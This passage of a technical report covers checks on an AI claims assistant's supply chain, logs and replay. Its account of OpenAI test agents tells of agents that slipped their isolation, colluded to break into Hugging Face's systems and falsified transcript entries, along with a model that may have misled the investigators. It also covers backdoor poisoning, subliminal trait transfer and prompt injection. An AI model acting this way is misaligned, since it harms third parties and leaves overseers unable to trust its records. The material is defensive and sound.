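A signature from whoever made the copy shows who published the file, but not that it came from the original weights, because a dishonest person can also sign a tampered copy. Nor can a reviewer assume that small differences are due to rounding. In Liu and Tsai's tests, legitimate variation could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit.

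Reproducing a quantized copy exactly from the original weights doesn't show that the copy is safe, because an attacker may have designed those weights so that quantization brings out the harm even without tampering.

### From build statements to an admission decision

A build attestation is a signed statement that a particular process took certain inputs and produced a file with a certain hash. The reviewer checks the signature, confirms that the signer is the build system the insurer trusts, and compares the file's hash with the one in the statement. The reviewer also has to read the list of inputs, because an authentic statement may list an unapproved dataset. An attacker who controls the build machine can still use it to sign a false statement.

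*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) turns these checks into a "promotion gate", a program that every outside file must pass before a company trains on it or deploys it. The paper separates claims about training (the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs) from claims about the release, which include whether the file format is safe, whether the file contains code, what scanners found and which permissions it needs. Signatures tie the claims to the file's hash, so nobody can attach a good report to a different model.

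The gate first checks the file's format. Files in some older model formats can run hidden code as soon as a program opens them, so the gate does not load them in the normal way. It then verifies any signatures and attestations and scans the contents. It can also use warnings from security tools that monitor the file as it runs, such as a warning that the file tried to contact an unknown server. Finally, it allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has reviewed it, and records the reasons.

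Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or better evidence of origin. If a test run then shows suspicious network activity, the gate blocks the model. At the insurer, the backup LLM would probably be quarantined too, because nobody can link it to the signed original.

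This is a position paper, and its evaluation is only a plan. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious models and models with backdoors, and measure delay and false alarms. They define coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's rules fires. A gate that quarantined every file could have very high coverage, so the false-alarm figures will matter at least as much. They accept that static checks cannot fully detect a subtle backdoor.

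### Signing each request to a tool

Even if every file is approved, the assistant may still send a bad payment request. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) extends signing to every call a model makes to a tool. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect LLMs to tools, but it does not itself require anyone to authenticate a request.

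Their "manifest" records one request rather than listing files. It contains what the user can see, the technical details (such as the tool and its permissions) and a timestamp. Software outside the model puts these fields into a fixed order, checks them against written rules and signs their hash. Another check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and a tamper-evident log stores the result.

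The paper bounds an attacker's chance of success as

P ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε / T + 2^(−κ)

The first and last terms cover forged signatures and broken hashes, and they are practically zero with typical values. The middle term covers replayed requests, where T is how long a request stays valid and ε is the timing uncertainty. With T at the paper's example of 300 seconds and ε at three seconds, this term is 1%, which makes timing the weak point. A time limit alone would also accept a copy sent ten seconds after the original, so the insurer's code should refuse any request it has already seen.

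Jamshidi and colleagues tested up to 50,000 mostly synthetic requests at a time, some deliberately invalid. In four simulated settings, including finance and healthcare, the system rejected 98.7% to 99.4% of the invalid requests, and checking took less than 5 milliseconds on average. They then removed one protection at a time. Without signatures, the share of invalid requests that got through rose from 0.8% to 18.7%. Without the time check, detection of replayed requests fell from 99.1% to 22.8%.

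These results support the general design, but they are hard to rely on. About 20% of verifications failed, and delays in withdrawing old keys were among the main causes. If legitimate requests failed at that rate, the insurer would have 2,000 failures a day. The paper's table of settings also has unfilled placeholders for the random seed and the number of runs, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

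The signature shows only that a request was permitted, not that the decision behind it was sound, so the system will sign even a request for a fraudulent claim if the request meets every rule.

### Attestation from a hosted model's hardware

The insurer cannot hash the hosted model's weights, so it needs evidence from the supplier's machines, which some processors can provide. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and when the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that loads. A customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with those hashes. The customer checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match approved software. The customer sends data only after these checks pass, and encrypts it so that only this software can read it.

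In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which lets phones send private requests to the company's larger models. In outline, the phone checks the first server's attestation before it opens an encrypted channel, and the servers inside the system check one another before they pass the request on. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's network address.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed the service in 2025 and found that timing differences in the relay could, under some conditions, help identify a user. Google judged this risk to be low. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation code that could let an attacker interrupt the service. It concluded overall that Google had strongly limited what a rogue employee could see, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise.

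That exception matters to the insurer, which doubts the supplier as a whole. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) goes further. Apple publishes its server software in a public log, and its phones send requests only to servers whose software hashes appear there. Outsiders can inspect the software and see whether Apple has added a new version.

The hardware can fail too. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a supplier always has.

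Both services exist mainly to protect users' privacy. An insurer would need an attestation that also covers the weights, the template and the serving software, and ties them to the insurer's own requests. In an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif claims that no production system signs each output in a way that links it to a model version and its training data. Sharif is arguing for a new standard and so has a reason to stress the gap, but the insurer should not assume that its supplier is an exception.

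### Testing for a different model

Without attestation, a customer can compare outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, made this a formal statistical test. They collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and count how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, answers should agree as often across the sets as within them. The measure is

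D = (agreement within set A) + (agreement within set B) − 2 × (agreement between A and B)

In the toy model from the customer-support example, suppose the contract specifies a temperature of 1, but the supplier uses 2. Two tokens sampled at T = 1 agree 46.7% of the time, two at T = 2 agree 32.2% of the time, and one from each agree 37.2% of the time. D is then 0.467 + 0.322 − 2 × 0.372 = 0.045. If the settings were identical, D would be zero, apart from chance variation. To allow for that variation, the tester also calculates D for many pairs of sets that both come from the trusted copy, and checks whether the D between the supplier's model and the trusted copy is unusually large by comparison.

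With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting a range of changes, such as quantization, so it missed a typical change in a little under a quarter of attempts. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A wrong template would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the companies cheated.

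Later work has made the tests cheaper and harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) uses queries that look like normal traffic, so that a supplier cannot easily spot a test and send it to the real model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) requests a single token and tracks its probability over time. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it works only if the supplier reveals probabilities. A tester who has the weights can also run a stricter check by recomputing the supplier's outputs.

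The insurer has no trusted copy, but it can collect a few thousand answers on the day it approves the assistant and repeat the same prompts every week. A clear difference means that something has changed since approval, so the reviewer knows to ask the supplier about it. The supplier may have a good reason for the change. The comparison doesn't show whether the approved model was the one in the contract.

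### Poisoned data behind a valid signature

A model that passes every check could still contain a backdoor. Even if the weights are authentic, the supplier built them from the datasets it declared, and they run on the right hardware, those datasets may include data that an attacker wrote.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Many people had assumed that attackers would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished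 model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, varying the amount of training data and running each set-up three times.

A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

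Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and in a claims assistant it would mostly be a nuisance. A backdoor that approves claims containing an odd phrase would be worse, and the pretraining experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to create one. They also don't show what happens in models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or whether such a backdoor survives the later training that commercial models receive. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which may be the hardest part. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, so a small share of bad data is no longer a good reason to assume a model is safe.

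Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a preference from another model's outputs, even when those outputs never mention it. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model, the "student", on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

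More worrying traits transferred too. When the teacher had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code, the student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for comparison models. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues explain the effect mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about. The need for a shared starting point narrows the risk, but developers often train a model on the outputs of a closely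 related one. The experiments used artificial tasks, and it is unclear which traits transfer in ordinary development.

### Whether an audit of the training data would help

An auditor with access to all the data could look for poison directly, but would be unlikely to find it by reading a small random sample. The largest model in the poisoning study trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3.1 million. Liu and Tsai find the same relationship for random checks on tampered files, where the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the total number of items divided by the number of bad ones.

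Software can scan every document and would probably catch long runs of random tokens, but a careful attacker would write fluent text instead. An auditor could also trace where documents came from and look for many new pages by one author that share an unusual phrase. This seems more promising than judging each page alone.

Reading the data is almost useless for detecting subliminal learning. When Cloud and colleagues gave the number sequences to other models and asked them to identify the trait, the models failed. A record of which model wrote the data, and whether that model and the student started from the same weights, would help. The G7's entries for lineage and synthetic data cover most of this. If a developer later finds that a teacher model was faulty, the record also shows which other models learned from it.

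The insurer will rarely see such a record, but it can ask its supplier whether other models generated any of the training data, which ones, and how the supplier tested them. The answers belong in the bill of materials as the supplier's claims, with "unknown" where there is no answer.

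## Checking that the record of a run is complete and can be replayed

A bill of materials lists the parts the insurer approved. When a customer disputes a decision, the insurer also has to know what those parts did on the day it was made. Suppose the customer with the ruined rug asked for 240 euros in March, was refused, and complains in September. By then the insurer has edited the template twice, the supplier has updated the model, and nobody remembers the case.

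The reviewer can reconstruct the refusal only from what the pipeline stored at the time.

| Part of the record | Entry for the rug claim | Question it lets the reviewer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model's version name; hashes of the template, filter and index | Has anything changed since March? |
| Full prompt | The exact text that went to the model | Did the whole email reach the model? |
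| Retrieved text | The clause on water damage | Did the retriever find the right clause? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit | Could an unlikely token have caused the refusal? |
| Tool calls | The policy look-up and its result | Did the model receive the right customer's data? |
| Outputs | The model's raw output and the reply that went out | Did the model refuse, or did the filter? |
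| Approvals | Who approved this template, when and for which claims | Was the assistant working within its approved limits? |

Approvals are the easiest part of the record to forget, because they are usually in emails and meeting notes rather than in software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping them in the same record as the technical events. It defines an audit trail as a chronological record of both kinds of event, stored so that an auditor can detect later changes.

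They imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which template and settings it used, which customers could reach it, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies this information is spread across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

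### A design for an audit trail

The design has three layers. Small programs called emitters record an event whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures the system. A store keeps the events in order and accepts only additions. Auditors use search tools to retrieve events, such as all those recorded for one deployment between two dates.

Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

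People enter three kinds of event in the log themselves. An approval authorises something, an attestation states that something is true (such as that the company has a licence for its data), and a waiver permits an exception to a normal control, ideally with an end date. If the engineer who raises the payment limit for a test forgets to lower it, a simple program can find the problem by checking the log for a limit that is still high after its waiver has expired.

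The design also allows for companies that will not share their logs. The model's supplier could give the insurer a signed reference to an event in its own log, along with a few details such as a version name and a hash. An auditor with access to both companies could later open the event and check that it matches. This seems realistic to ask of a supplier, since the supplier would reveal almost nothing in advance.

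Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design can work. It connects to common training and web software, takes approvals through a command-line form, and includes a program that checks the log for tampering. Their evidence is this library, a short example log, and a description of what the trail would have contained in the mortgage case and in a hospital that uses an assistant to draft notes. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements of delay or storage, and they did not test the trail with real auditors. The insurer should therefore treat the paper as a good list of what to record, and measure the delay and storage itself.

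They also warn that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes. If someone changed the template on 3 March and refusals rose on 4 March, the change may be the cause, but the reviewer has to run the old and new templates on the same claims to find out.

### A hash chain worked by hand

To make tampering detectable, the library computes a SHA-256 hash over each entry and the hash of the entry before it. For the first entry, the fixed word "GENESIS" replaces the previous hash. SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy hash behaves similarly. It starts from 123, and for each entry it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment in euros, and keeps the last three digits.

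| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 7 × 123 + 240 = 1,101 | 101 |
| 2 | 490 | 7 × 101 + 490 = 1,197 | 197 |
| 3 | 120 | 7 × 197 + 120 = 1,499 | 499 |

Suppose a clerk helped a friend to the 490 euros and later changes the entry to 90. The checking program recalculates the second hash as 797, finds 197 in the log, and reports a mismatch at entry 2. If the clerk replaces the stored hash with 797 as well, the third entry fails, because 7 × 797 + 120 = 5,699 gives 699 instead of 499. Deleting the second entry also makes the third one fail. (The toy would miss a change from 490 to 1,490, which leaves the last three digits the same, but SHA-256 would not.)

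A clerk who can rewrite all the later entries can still produce a chain with no mismatches, which now ends in 699. Removing the final entry also leaves a valid chain, which ends in 197. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain shows whether anyone has altered or truncated the log, but it can reveal these two changes only if somebody else has a copy of the last hash. They suggest signatures or an outside timestamping service for stronger protection. The insurer could simply send the latest hash to its external auditor every hour, so that a dishonest employee could rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection.

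A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the pipeline never logged. Suppose the payment tool paid the 490 euros while the logging program was down. The log then contains only the payments of 240 and 120 euros, with the hashes 101 and 827, and the checking program correctly finds nothing wrong. The chain protects the entries in the log whether they are true or false.

To find the missing payment, the reviewer has to compare the log with something outside it, such as the bank statement. The insurer can also prevent the gap by having the payment tool make each payment only after it receives confirmation that the log entry has been stored. If logging fails, payments stop. This will annoy customers, but the insurer will notice the fault within minutes.

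### Privacy and storage

The text takes little space to store. If each request leads to three model calls with 20 kilobytes of text each, the insurer's 10,000 daily requests produce 600 megabytes a day, or about 220 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The log's contents are more of a problem, because customers' emails about claims contain bank details, home addresses and sometimes medical information, and a complete log collects all of it in one place. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to raw text. When their library monitors a running service, it records a hash of each request and response, the time taken, and optionally a short preview.

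Storing only a hash of each email protects customers, but it means the run can't be replayed from the record alone. If the customer still has the email from March, the reviewer can hash it and confirm it is the one the assistant received. If the customer has deleted it, nobody can recover the text from the hash.

A sensible compromise is to put hashes in the chain and the full text in a separate encrypted store that few employees can open and that logs each access. The insurer can then delete old text without invalidating the chain, but it should keep the text for at least as long as customers can dispute a decision, because a run cannot be replayed after its text is deleted.

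Short values can often be recovered from their hashes by guessing. For example, there are only 50,000 possible payments up to 500 euros, counting in cents, so anyone with the log could hash all of them and find the matching amount. To prevent this, the system can add a long random value to each entry before hashing it and store that value with the full text.

### Coverage as a number

Coverage is the share of events that the record contains. At 94% coverage, 600 of the claims assistant's 10,000 daily requests go unrecorded. If each led to the largest payment, 300,000 euros a day could leave the account without an entry in the log.

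Large AI developers have gaps of this size too. CNA reported in October 2026 that METR, an AI safety research group, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

The total has to come from outside the log, because a request missing from the log is also missing from the log's own count. The insurer can get the number of emails from the mail server, the number of model calls from the supplier's invoice, and the number of payments from the bank. A program can match every payment to its log entry.

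Where matching takes human effort, the reviewer can check a random sample. If the log contains 94 of 100 sampled events, it probably contains between 87% and 98% of all events. Even if it contains all 100, up to 3% of events could still be missing, which would be 300 requests a day.

The reviewer also has to find out which events are missing, because software faults tend to affect one type of request. If, for example, a fault dropped every email with an attachment, claims with photographs of the damage would be missing from the log and from every statistic the insurer calculated from it. Random gaps would matter less, because the recorded 94% would give a fair picture of the rest and an attack that took ten emails would almost certainly leave some trace. A reviewer should therefore ask for coverage by type of request and be suspicious of a single high figure.

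### Why the same prompt can give another answer

Even with a perfect record, running the model again may produce a different answer. Sampling is one reason, but a recorded seed makes the sampling repeatable, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the most likely token. Hosted models' answers still vary at temperature zero.

The variation starts with rounding, which also made the quantized copies hard to reproduce. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first two, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different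 totals depending on the order.

A chip does thousands of calculations in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations an LLM uses to produce an answer almost never depend on which calculation finishes first. If a server processes exactly the same group of requests twice, it gets exactly the same results. The lab therefore argues that the many engineers who blame the chip for the change in order between two runs are mostly wrong.

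To save time, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the software divides up long sums. On a quiet server, it might split a sum of 1,000 numbers into four parts and add up the parts at the end, while on a busy one it might do the whole sum in one go. The assistant's answer about the rug can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the supplier's service at that moment.

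To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

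The company then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical.

This makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, which some improvements then reduced to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another program for running models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%. A supplier is unlikely to accept the slowdown for all of its traffic, but might offer replayable runs at a higher price for decisions that customers can dispute.

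Like batch size, the number and type of chips can significantly change a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse for models that reason at length, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. A record for replay should therefore include the hardware and the version of the serving software.

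In the toy model, looking up the order scored 2.5 and escalating the case scored 1.35, a gap too large for any realistic rounding error to reverse. Rounding error could easily reverse scores of 2.500 and 2.499. This is a problem for the insurer because near ties are probably more common in borderline claims, which customers are also more likely to dispute.

The insurer can still replay everything except the model. It feeds the model's recorded output from March into the March version of the parser and filter, with a dummy payment tool connected. The result should match the log exactly. If it doesn't, either the code differs from the version in the record or the record is incomplete.

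The reviewer can test the model itself by sending it the recorded prompt 100 times, if the supplier still offers the same version. If the model refuses the claim 97 times, the refusal in March was typical. If it refuses only three times, the refusal in March was unusual, and the insurer should probably pay.

### Checking an output against a trusted copy

Someone who has the model's weights can check whether the approved model could have produced the recorded output, allowing for rounding, without having to reproduce it exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by using the same random seed as the supplier.

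Their method relies on a sampling procedure that many serving programs use. The program generates a random number for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn from the right distribution, this picks each token with its softmax probability. The seed determines the random numbers, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

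In the toy model at T = 1, a seed might give these totals:

| Next token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.24 | 2.59 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | −0.40 | −1.40 |

The trusted copy picks "look up the order". If the supplier's record has "escalate the case" instead, the gap between the totals is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the record has "deny the request", the gap is 4.00, which is too large for rounding to plausibly explain. The verifier calculates this gap for every token in the output, limits the influence of extreme values, and averages the results. It raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs normally produce.

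Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in parallel. The supplier's only extra work is using an agreed seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the supplier was honest, over 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The method could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the real model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly wrong set-up usually picks the same token as the right one.

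The method was weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For the largest model, it then had trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although combining the gaps differently mostly fixed this. One honest program differed from the others about as much as a deliberate reduction in precision did. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable, so a contract for "the same model" should also specify how much numerical variation is allowed.

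One alternative is for the supplier to send a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. The paper's version of this detected a 4-bit copy from two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the approved model would compute those activations when given that text. A dishonest supplier could produce the text some other way and calculate the fingerprint with the approved model afterwards.

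Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a supplier prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, offer the strongest guarantee, but they are far too slow at present. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system takes about 800 seconds to prove a single step, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

The insurer can use the seed method on its backup LLM, because it has the file. For the hosted model, only the supplier or an auditor with access to the weights could run the check. The insurer can still ask for a seed with every answer and store it, so that an auditor could verify the answer later. A successful check would show that the approved model, with the approved settings, refused the rug claim, but not that the refusal was correct.

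### When the record is too large to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

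Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including each agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts). Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average were two million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 50 years to read them all.

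The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of model access, or around $300 per transcript, that OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it.

The AI agents' analysis was often unreliable. One agent missed a large part of the data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying, and one described a plainly malicious action without making that clear. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They still judge that the investigation would have been impossible in the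 time available without AI help, which is hard to dispute given the amount of text.

The record had gaps too. The transcripts gave a start and end time but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To measure coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied.

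How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected the findings. On their first visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI later added a much larger set covering nearly every agent that used the board, which led the investigators to revise their report substantially. A reviewer who receives a selection of logs should ask for the search that produced it.

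METR also estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests. They found no larger deception, but admit that a sufficiently good one might not be visible in the transcripts. A second record that the agent cannot influence helps with this problem, while a hash chain would not have. At the insurer, the payment tool and the bank should therefore each keep their own record of every transfer, and the reviewer should trust those records over anything the model wrote.

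OpenAI had all this data and still did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

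The claims assistant handles 70,000 requests a week, too many for the insurer's employees to read. If the insurer gives the job to another model, it has to test that model's judgement too. Ordinary code can do part of the work more reliably. It can add up the payments every hour, count how many went to the same bank account, compare the totals with the bank's, and alert an employee when a figure is unusual. Staff can then read in full the claims behind each alert and a random sample of the others, since the code detects only the patterns that someone thought to program.

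## Tracing how untrusted text could cause an action

The insurer can use its audit trail to see which email came before a bad payment. Before the insurer approves the assistant, the reviewer also has to find out which emails could cause one. The main concern is prompt injection. NIST uses the terms agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection for attacks that place an outsider's instruction in something an agent reads for its work, such as an email, a website or a code repository.

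### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that it resembles. In SQL injection, somebody types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a careless program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. But Willison writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make an LLM follow the instructions in one kind of text and not in another.

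The obstacle is that the model receives the template and the email as a single sequence of tokens, all of which affect its scores. Engineers can put markers around the email and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are tokens too. Even if training makes their influence very strong, a hostile email can still contain words that shift the scores back. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that an LLM does not distinguish between data and instructions and has only a "next token". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

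NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats prompt injection as a risk that no product a company buys can eliminate. It recommends judging the impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. An NCSC official adds in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

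To apply this test, a reviewer finds out which text can reach the model and which actions the model can request. The reviewer does not need to predict what the model will do.

### Tracing the paths in the claims assistant

The reviewer first lists everything that enters the prompt and marks it by who can write it.

| Input | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Template and tool descriptions | The insurer's engineers |
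| Email and attachments | Anyone with an email address |
| Customer's record | Staff; customers, who can change their own address and bank account online |
| Policy passages | Staff who edit the index |
| Claim file | Staff, the assistant, and anyone who sent an earlier email about the claim |

The reviewer then labels each action with the harm an outsider could do by controlling it, and looks for a safeguard that does not depend on the model.

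| Action | Worst outcome | Control in code |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a claim | Another customer's data enters the prompt | The tool opens only policies that belong to the confirmed sender |
| Pay | Money goes to an attacker | The tool pays only the account in the customer's record, once per request, up to 500 euros |
| Reply | Private data or a harmful link goes out in the insurer's name | The reply goes only to the address on record, and code removes links |
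| Pass to an employee | A false summary misleads the employee | The screen shows the original email next to the summary |

Five inputs and four actions make 20 possible paths. The model reads all the inputs together, so the reviewer should assume that any input can influence any action. The insurer's engineers intend only the four paths that start at the template, which leaves 16 to cut or check.

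Searching for copied text will not find all of these paths. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that influence can also pass through rewording, through a decision, or through memory from one session to the next. If a customer writes "two hundred and forty", the payment request contains only the number 240. A hostile sentence sent in May can stay in the claim file until the look-up tool returns it in July. Their program NeuroTaint traces such influence in the records of past runs, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop a payment. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it traced influence much better than FIDES, an earlier design that labels data by origin and secrecy.

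The strongest control is to cut a path by taking a choice away from the model. If the payment tool ignores any account number the model supplies, an email cannot directly redirect the money. A thief with a customer's password could still change the account online and then send a claim. The insurer's rule against paying accounts that changed in the past 30 days would block this if code enforces it. Signing each tool request, as described earlier, would not help because the signature does not show who influenced the request.

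The insurer can't cut the path from the email to the decision on the claim, because the assistant has to read the email to settle the claim. It can only limit how much a dishonest customer could gain. If code allows one automatic payment per policy every three months, no one could take more than 2,000 euros a year per policy.

To test the controls, the reviewer can again replace the model with a script. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, which inserts the malicious tool call directly into the agent's run so that the result depends mostly on the enforcement code. Even with no defence, some of the inserted calls did no harm because the data they needed wasn't there yet. The insurer's reviewer should therefore run each test with the controls off first, to avoid mistaking an attack that would have failed anyway for one the controls stopped.

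### Filters and trained refusals

Many products rely instead on making the model less likely to follow an injected instruction. A filter, often another model, looks for hostile text and removes it. Engineers can also mark the untrusted text in the prompt ("spotlighting") or repeat the real task after it ("sandwiching"). Developers train models to ignore instructions in data and to refuse suspicious requests.

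Results vary a lot. Most of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. In *Kairos* (2026), 28.3% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent based on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. The success rate was 14.4% with sandwiching and 30.8% with spotlighting.

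The choice of model can matter more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested 949 attacks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, probably because that model failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, even for attacks of this kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's score does not show general immunity, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

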